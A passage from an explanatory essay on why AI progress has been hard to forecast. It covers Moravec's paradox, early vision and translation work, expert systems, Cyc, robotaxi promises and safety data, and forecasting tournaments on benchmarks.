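Moravec also estimated the size of the gap. He compared the circuits in the retina that detect edges and motion with programs that do the same, and concluded that matching one retina would take a billion computations a second, as many as a leading supercomputer could do. Scaling this up, he estimated ten trillion a second for the whole brain. He judged that average computers were a million times worse than people at perceiving and moving, but a million times better at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 digits and published the result in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion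 digits.

Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder to program than abstract reasoning. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. Playing chess well seems more impressive than seeing because far fewer people can do it.

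The robots and the calculations are good evidence that the gap existed, but they don't show that evolution caused it. Mind Matters (2018), an outlet of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, doubts the evolutionary explanation. It argues that chess strategy derives from warfare, which is probably older than recorded history and was never easy, and that walking is hard to learn and hard to teach. The first point shows that an old activity can remain difficult. The second is weaker, because infants learn to walk without anyone explaining how, as we would expect from Moravec's account.

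A simpler explanation is that chess gives a program very little information to process. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so about 240 bits describe the whole board. A colour photograph of a million pixels takes 24 million bits, about 100,000 times as many, and most of them are irrelevant to the question being asked. Moravec noted that reasoning programs worked from small amounts of clean information that people had prepared, and that camera data was too bulky and noisy for them. This explanation is compatible with his, since evolution may be why people handle such data so well.

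The paradox may also come partly from the choice of examples. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a light is on, and some are hard for both, such as finding a proof that has escaped mathematicians for centuries. People illustrating the paradox tend to leave these out. In 1983 Allen Newell, one of the inventors of the General Problem Solver, called it a myth that the higher reasoning functions were relatively easy to automate and that the functions people share with animals were very difficult. The paradox is a sound warning against judging how hard a task is to automate by how much effort it seems to take, but it can't be used to rank tasks by difficulty.

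### A summer's work on vision

MIT's Summer Vision Project is the best-known case of researchers underestimating the difficulty of sight. In his memo of 7 July, *The Summer Vision Project*, Seymour Papert (1966) planned to use the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system", and he assigned parts of the job to eleven people. That plan was more modest than the one in many retellings, in which somebody gave a student the problem of vision to solve over one summer.

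Their programs were to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects. In July the group would work on balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, whose faces each had a uniform colour or texture, against a plain background. In August it would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

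One program would search for connected regions with constant surface properties. Another would trace each region's boundary and break it into segments. The side of a cylinder, for example, is bounded by two parallel straight lines alternating with two parallel curves, one outward and one inward. If a region matched this description, the system could identify the object as a cylinder.

This is a sensible description of a cylinder, but finding the regions is harder than it sounds. The light that reaches a camera depends on both the surface and the illumination. Suppose white paper reflects 80 per cent of the light and grey card reflects 20 per cent. If the paper is in shadow and receives 100 units of light, it reflects 80. If the card is under a lamp and receives 400 units, it also reflects 80. The camera records the same brightness for both, while a person sees white paper and grey card without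 noticing that they have corrected for the lamp. Papert's plan included ratios of the light passing through different colour filters. These ratios stay the same when the lamp gets brighter, so they help to tell a red brick from a blue one, but they can't separate white from grey.

Leslie Lamport, who later became a leading computer scientist, was one of the eleven. He comments in *Summer Vision Programs* that he doesn't remember the document describing what he apparently wrote that summer, and that it is "of no technical interest". Minsky and Papert were still describing the laboratory's vision work in detail in their *1968–1969 Progress Report*. We can't tell from this which of the summer's goals the group met, but the plan had allowed a month for recognising bricks, and several years later the robots took hours to pick up blocks.

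### The box in the pen

Translation depends on unnoticed knowledge in much the same way. The clearest example comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who coined the term "first-step fallacy". Six years before the government's ALPAC committee reported on machine translation, Bar-Hillel (1960) asked in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* how a machine could translate the sentence "The box was in the pen". It comes from a four-sentence story about a small boy who is delighted to find his lost toy box.

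In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy looking for his toy box, to show why machine translation is difficult. He assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Many languages use different words for them, so a translator has to choose. Grammar doesn't help, since both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.

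The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start research on machine translation, had argued that a word's meaning becomes unambiguous when enough of the words on each side are taken into account. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who use their own knowledge. The story never mentions the sizes of boxes and pens, so a machine could not find them even by reading all of it. Listing words that tend to occur together would not help either. A rule that associates "pen" with "inkstand" correctly picks the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but wrongly makes the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

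When Bar-Hillel showed colleagues the example, they usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and called this "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do so in the same situations.

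Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and thought they might be rare in scientific articles. But if they occur at all, a person has to check the output. He also warned against being impressed by partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program that settled all but four words, with three options left for each, would reduce them to 81. If there were 30,000 to start with, the program would have eliminated 99.7 per cent of them. But more than two-fifths of the selecting would remain by Ashby's measure, because choosing one rendering from 30,000 takes 14.9 bits and choosing one from 81 takes 6.3. Bar-Hillel expected the remainder to be far harder than the part already done, because it needs knowledge that isn't in the text.

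Bar-Hillel's diagnosis was correct, but he drew too strong a conclusion from it. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could find the right meaning of "pen", and Bar-Hillel (1962) added that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. He had considered only the possibility that people would put the knowledge into the machine.

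### Rules taken from experts

Expert systems avoided the need for a universal encyclopedia by covering a single field. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986), most of what such a system does depends on knowledge that experts have put into words and programmers have stored explicitly. The method therefore suits jobs that people can already explain.

Configuring computers was such a job. Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) chose from a huge range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked each order, and much of their knowledge was written down in manuals. After several attempts at an ordinary program had failed, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built R1, which DEC renamed XCON. It consisted of if-then rules. A rule might add a disk controller if the order included a disk drive but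 no controller for it. Each rule that applied changed the description of the order, which could make further rules apply, until the configuration was complete.

XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. That page and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* both put the savings at $25 million a year. DEC itself claimed $40 million, and the system cost many millions, according to notes from the University of Auckland. Even savings of $25 million a year would make XCON a commercial success.

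The difficulty with the expert system R1 was keeping it correct. Polit, an insider, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that it had about 750 rules when it reached DEC in 1980. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had 1,000 rules, and by 1984 it had 2,500. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and DEC trained people to do it with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

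XCON's builders had reported that refining and extending such a system was quite easy. After seven years it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year as DEC's products changed. That meant about twelve rule changes every working day, and changing one rule could affect how others behaved. Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the system's most serious drawback. DEC eventually developed a new programming language to rewrite the system in a form that was easier to maintain.

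Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly outside the situations their authors had in mind. Moravec's example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. The program contained no description of what a bicycle, a disease or a person was, and a doctor would never think to tell the programmers that bicycles don't get infections.

Companies gave up these systems mainly for reasons other than brittleness. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on a group of commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. Gill found that the short-lived systems had generally failed because users didn't accept them, the developers left, priorities changed, or the company struggled to move from development to maintenance, rather than for technical or economic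 reasons. Some of these are ordinary management problems, but losing a developer matters more when somebody has to keep rewriting the system's knowledge to keep it up to date.

XCON's success helped set off a wave of publicity around 1982, the year Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project. The plan was to spend ten years building computers that used many processors at once to reason by logic, and that could eventually converse, translate and give expert advice. The government spent roughly 54 billion yen, or about $400 million. By the time the project ended in 1992, its researchers had built working parallel computers and software for them. They had not built machines that could use everyday language and knowledge as planned, because faster logic could not make up for the knowledge the machines lacked.

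In 1991, Moravec dismissed expert systems, logic programming, massive parallelism and neural nets as fads of the 1980s. He observed that each had produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

### Writing down common sense

Cyc was an attempt to build something close to the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His team planned to write out the everyday knowledge that other programs lacked, such as the fact that people can't be in two places at once, in a logical language. Moravec described it as a ten-year project whose leaders expected the finished database to contain over 100 million sentences.

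The chairs were a minor obstacle to this plan, because a general rule about numbers lets a program work out that eight is more than five without anyone entering each comparison. The amount of other knowledge was a bigger problem. Somebody who wrote one correct sentence a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 800 years to write 100 million. Moravec also worried about how facts would interact. A hundred million sentences form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, and a program that answers a question has to find the few that matter.

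Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023. By then the project had taken well over a thousand person-years, and its database held tens of millions of statements. After nearly four decades, the database was still smaller than it was once planned to be after ten years. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Businesses and government agencies used parts of it, but it never became a general source of common sense for other programs.

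People can easily state the facts in Cyc when asked, such as that a playpen is bigger than a toy box, but nobody would think to list in advance the millions of such facts that a story might depend on. Vision poses a further problem because people can't explain how they see, so interviewing the members of Papert's group would not have revealed how they recognised a cup.

### Learning from examples

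People who can't explain how they recognise a cup can still label a photograph "cup". A learning system needs only such labels from them, not a description of a cup or a cylinder, because training adjusts its connections to bring its guesses closer to the labels. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network in this way on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's competition, the correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for about 15 per cent of new pictures, against 26 per cent for the next-best entry.

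Work on language followed a similar course. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* contrasts early language programs, which relied on rules informed by linguistics, with GPT-3 and its successors. It treats the change as support for the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods using large amounts of computation beat methods built on human expertise. By contrast, Bar-Hillel's main survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, included a section criticising colleagues who overestimated statistics.

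A language model can learn about the size of playpens without anyone entering it. The model is trained to predict the next word of a text, and it can predict stories in which children climb into pens, or parents put toys in them, more easily if it has picked up what pens can hold. Bar-Hillel's four sentences don't give the sizes, but millions of other sentences imply them, so Weaver's idea of looking at more words works much better when the machine has also been trained on a lot of other text.

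Hector Levesque proposed a test of this ability in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. A typical question is "The sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide. What was too wide?" If "narrow" replaces "wide", the answer changes from the sofa to the door. Guessing gets half the questions right, and by about 2020 the best language models got around 90 per cent. This is weaker evidence of understanding than Levesque had hoped, because a model can sometimes answer from associations between words, and some of the questions had been on the internet for years. But the result refutes the claim that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen".

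Neither kind of system shows that the old problems were easy. The researchers of 1966 didn't have a million labelled photographs or a computer that could have used them. They wrongly assumed that they could supply the knowledge themselves. When this proved impossible, critics such as Bar-Hillel assumed that nobody could. Both groups overlooked how much a machine could learn from people who had never tried to explain anything to it.

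### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Moravec expected the first "universal robots" between 2000 and 2010. He thought a computer capable of a billion operations a second would let them clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. In December 2000, his *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* still pointed out how many essential physical tasks computers left untouched, from construction to cleaning. A single graphics chip now performs more than the ten trillion operations a second that he estimated for an entire human brain, yet robots still can't do most of what he expected from the first generation. Either his estimate was too low or computing power was not the main obstacle.

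He correctly predicted one method, that robots of the 2020s would rehearse tasks in simulation before attempting them. Many legged robots now learn to move this way. Thousands of simulated copies practise at once, where falls do no damage, and engineers then load the trained network into a real machine. Robots trained like this can run, climb stairs and get up after a fall.

Robots have been slower to learn skilled use of their hands. Simulating a foot on the ground is fairly easy, but simulating a shirt, a wet sponge or a drawer full of cutlery is much harder. The internet contains vast amounts of text and video but hardly any record of how firmly people grip things. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its 2024 model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot experience, roughly as long as a child is awake in its first two or three years. In April 2025 the company showed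 a successor tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes.

The evolutionary explanation does not fit this order well. Animals walked and ran hundreds of millions of years before primates had skilful hands, so running should have been the harder skill to give a machine. The amount of practice a machine can get explains the order better. It also helps explain why AI systems were settling open mathematical questions in January 2026 while housework remained difficult, since a computer can check a formal proof in moments, while a robot practising housework has to wash a real pan, which takes longer.

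In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. For chores the robot had not yet learned, 1X planned to have a human operator guide it remotely and to use the recordings for training. The operator can demonstrate a chore such as folding a shirt without having to explain how to do it.

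## Forecasts since 2015: driverless cars came late, language models came early

Moravec had expected robots that could clean and cook by 2010. Since 2015, forecasters have made a similar mistake by expecting driverless cars years too soon. Over the same period, language models and programs that play Go or take mathematics tests improved faster than many forecasters expected.

"Self-driving" can mean several things. On the car industry's scale, a Level 2 car steers and brakes but needs a driver who watches the road at all times. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as in one part of a city. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere. Level 5 cars do not yet exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute.

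### What the companies promised

Most of the promises in the table come from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk.

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need to get a driving licence | Late 2019 | Waymo ran a small taxi service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
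| Musk, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | End of 2017 | Teslas still needed a driver watching the road |
| Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | No such taxi; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People drove nearly all of them |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive |
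| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities | 2019 | GM postponed the launch |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 10,000 trips a week in May 2023 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Small services in two areas, with Tesla staff in the cars |

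These people ran companies or projects that needed investors and customers, so their promises are weak evidence of what engineers with nothing to sell expected. Gill Pratt, who led Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to Level 5.

Musk's million robotaxis were supposed to be cars that customers already owned, made driverless by a software update. In October 2026 Tesla owners could still get only a version of the software that needs supervision, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* reports that Tesla has told owners of cars with its HW3 computer, introduced in 2019, that the hardware can't support unsupervised driving. The company now says it may let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027,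 but only as part of its taxi network and inside that network's zones.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small operation in Austin in 2024. By December 2026 it was operating in 15 American markets and giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). That is about 71,000 rides a day, or 7 per cent of the million a day it had talked about in 2018. Waymo also lets 13- to 17-year-olds ride alone, as Urmson wanted for his son, in eight areas, starting with Phoenix in 2025.

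Even forecasts based on Waymo's actual growth have been too optimistic. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026 if the rate continued. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that in November Waymo took its cars off all American freeways after several traffic incidents.

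Tesla's service is much smaller. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that Tesla's cars in Austin appeared to be running without supervision. By the end of September, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles. According to UA.News, they operate in parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on low-speed routes. In the San Francisco Bay Area, they still carry safety drivers.

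In September Tesla also began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Ford had promised a vehicle like this for 2021. Tesla added Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The federal road-safety agency is investigating how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets safety standards.

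Waymo publishes crash data for five areas, where its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its cars' crash record with that of human drivers on similar streets, leaving out freeways and adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent lower |
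| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent lower |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent lower |

The 95 per cent figure is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The gap for injuries of any kind has been stable as the miles have accumulated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers crash types rather than rates, cites a comparison after only 7.1 million miles that found 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

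The insurers' institute independently compared Waymo with human drivers for 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. It found 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to the company's own figure.

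Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing Waymo's new, sensor-filled cars with the average human-driven car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that unusual failures can get too little weight in combined figures. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which works out to only about three over Waymo's 271 million.

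IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies do not disclose their driverless mileage. Tesla's 2 million miles would be too few to learn much about serious crashes anyway, since human drivers in Waymo's areas have one about every 4.8 million miles.

### Rare situations

Engineers had cars that drove well most of the time long before they had a taxi service. In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only occasional human control. The public taxi service in Phoenix opened ten years later.

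Much of the remaining work was on rare situations, such as a ladder falling off a van or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each is unlikely on any given trip, but there are so many kinds that a car often encounters one. Suppose they fall into four groups, where each group has ten times as many kinds as the one before, but each kind is ten times rarer.

| Group | Kinds of situation | Each kind occurs once in | Any kind in the group occurs once in |
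|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
| B | 100 | 100,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
| C | 1,000 | 1 million miles | 1,000 miles |
| D | 10,000 | 10 million miles | 1,000 miles |

A car then meets an unusual situation every 250 miles on average. Engineers who solve the 1,110 kinds of situation in groups A, B and C have covered three-quarters of these encounters. The last quarter involves 10,000 kinds, so if each kind takes the same effort, it requires 90 per cent of the work.

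A car that can't handle group D would still look finished in a 20-mile demonstration, because 98 per cent of the time it would meet none of those situations. But if one in a hundred group D situations led to a serious crash, the car would have one every 100,000 miles, 48 times the human rate. To match human drivers, engineers would have to solve about 9,800 of the 10,000 kinds of situation in group D. They could not find most of these through their own driving, since each kind occurs once in 10 million miles and a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, by Waymo's estimate.

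The numbers in this example are invented, and treating every kind of situation as a separate job is too pessimistic. A trained network can often handle a new situation because it resembles a familiar one, and a car can slow down when its software is uncertain. Companies can also avoid part of the problem. Waymo keeps its cars to chosen areas, which removes many of these situations, and has remote staff who can advise a car that gets stuck.

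A large fleet also meets rare situations sooner. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026, enough to meet each kind of situation in group D five times on average. This may help explain why the service grew much faster after 2024, although money and permits mattered too.

### Go and mathematics

In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. By 2014 specialists expected it much sooner. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed about ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016. Lee lost four of the five games, though he had expected to lose at most one.

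Coulom's guess was reasonable given the methods of 2014. Go programs were improving steadily by playing out many random continuations from each position. DeepMind combined this kind of search with neural networks and much more computing power, so the earlier rate of improvement was a poor guide to later progress.

Forecasters made a similar mistake about AI test scores. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, estimated future scores on two tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and guessing scores about 25 per cent. MATH has problems from competitions for strong high-school students. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares the forecasts with the results.

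| Test | Best score when the test was new | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44 per cent | 57 per cent | 68 per cent |
| MATH | About 7 per cent | About 13 per cent | 50 per cent |

The superforecasters had thought a score above 20 per cent on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and he believed most of his colleagues were more pessimistic than he was.

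"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had warned that making models bigger was raising scores only slowly, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. New methods then broke the trend, as they had in Go. Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50 per cent, had extra training on mathematical text and wrote out its working. Its developers also had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer.

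Steinhardt did much better the following year. The July 2023 scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both fairly near the middle.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

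Some of these errors came from underestimating how much companies would spend. In the 2022 tournament, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

### What AI researchers expected

Two surveys by Katja Grace provide the clearest comparison between language and physical tasks. In 2016 she asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new, larger group the same questions. Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

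The 2016 group did well overall. The researchers dated six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90 per cent range. But Planned Obsolescence points out that games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming more quickly. For example, they expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, which had not happened by 2023. They expected a machine to write simple sorting programs by 2026, but Alexander dates this to 2021.

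The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected language models to improve much more slowly than they did. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

The count of nine to zero exaggerates the bias. Every date the 2022 group gave was 2024 or later, so when Alexander graded the answers in 2023, a forecast could already have proved too late but not yet too early. Three of the nine milestones had also been reached before the survey. One was beating top players at poker, which AI did in 2019 but the researchers expected in 2027.

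Alexander suspects that many researchers chose waiting times that sounded reasonable instead of working out dates. People who always say that a fairly hard task is about six years away would push their date back six years if asked again six years later. The typical date moved by three years, halfway between six and no change. The wording of the questions also mattered. In 2016 the median date was 2061 when Grace asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when the question was about automating every occupation.

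### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who follow AI closely have recently made better forecasts of AI test scores. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people in an AI Digest survey predicted results for the end of 2025. They were unusually optimistic about the speed of progress, as half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reviewed the results.

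| Test | What it measures | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60 per cent | 72.6 per cent |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent |

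(On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts.) Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI suggests the Cybench forecast was too low partly because some forecasters ignored the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published AI 2027, a more detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. They expected a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best result was still 80.9 per cent at the end of the year. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they forecast, though they judged most of their predictions without numbers to be roughly on schedule.

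AI was therefore moving more slowly than AI 2027 had predicted but faster than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had expected. Whether forecasts about language models have been too optimistic or too pessimistic depends heavily on the forecaster.

### Test scores and working products

The direction of forecasters' errors also depends on what they were forecasting. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecasts showed no clear bias overall, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though the difference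 could have been chance.

This fits the idea that test scores rise faster than people expect while effects outside the laboratory lag behind. But Prieto warns that some of the other measures had little to do with progress in AI. The computing questions, for example, included the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT was released or soon after.

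Revenue is a better measure of whether people find a product useful, and the 2025 forecasters underestimated it. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The same forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 per cent did.

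Robotaxis still bring in little money by comparison. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

Language models and driverless cars differ in how many mistakes their users can accept. People who ask a language model for a draft or a piece of code can usually check it before they use it, and a bad answer may waste only a few minutes, so a company can sell a model that still makes frequent mistakes. A robotaxi passenger can't check each turn in advance, so the car has to handle most rare situations before the company can remove the driver.

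Driverless cars would also have seemed to arrive early if they had been judged by a test of driving skill. The car that could handle groups A, B and C would score 75 per cent on a test drawn from the unusual situations it meets, which would be an excellent score on most of the benchmarks above. Likewise, high scores don't mean that language models can do a whole job unsupervised. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks running at once.

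## Whether past overconfidence predicts future difficulty

The difficulty claim treats the record of late and failed AI projects as a guide to the problems that remain. The argument has three steps:

1. Past estimates of how hard AI would be were too low.
2. Today's estimates resemble them.
3. So today's estimates are probably too low as well.

The argument is inductive, so true premises would make its conclusion likely but not certain. How likely depends on how consistent the past errors were and whether their causes persist.

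### Why people might repeat the mistake

Past errors predict future ones better if they come from habits of thought that people still have. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gave such an explanation in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She described cycles in which optimistic predictions and heavy investment gave way to disappointment and less funding. Driverless cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions had all proved much harder to develop than many people expected. She attributed the cycles partly to how little people understand intelligence, and described four fallacies that make researchers overconfident.

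One of the fallacies Mitchell describes is the first-step fallacy. Another is the assumption that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. A third is describing programs in words normally used for people, which misleads the researchers themselves. Drew McDermott had complained about this in 1976, eight years before he warned of an "AI Winter". He wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. The fourth is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. If intelligence also depends on having a body, a fast computer with a clever program may still lack something essential.

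None of these mistakes depends on 1950s technology, so Mitchell's argument is stronger than a list of failed predictions. But one of her three examples was soon out of date, because within two years millions of people were having conversations with ChatGPT.

By July 2026, Mitchell agreed that "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are more accurate than ordinary language models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), she questions whether those steps reflect what happens inside the model, and whether people can trust a right answer reached for the wrong reason. She cites a study in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on the answer, so "thinking" may be another misleading name that makes people overrate a system. But she also reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics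 in May, so a system with a misleading name can still solve hard problems.

Psychologists explain optimistic schedules more generally by the **planning fallacy**, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects ran late. According to *Backward planning*, researchers have found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), 37 psychology students estimated how long they would take to finish their theses. Their average estimate was 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could. They took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than their worst-case estimate.

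Buehler and colleagues found that people imagine their plan unfolding and pay little attention to how long similar tasks took them before. When they do remember past delays, they explain them in ways that make them seem irrelevant. They don't underestimate how long other people will take. In later studies, even people who reported that they usually finished a little late were just as optimistic about their current project.

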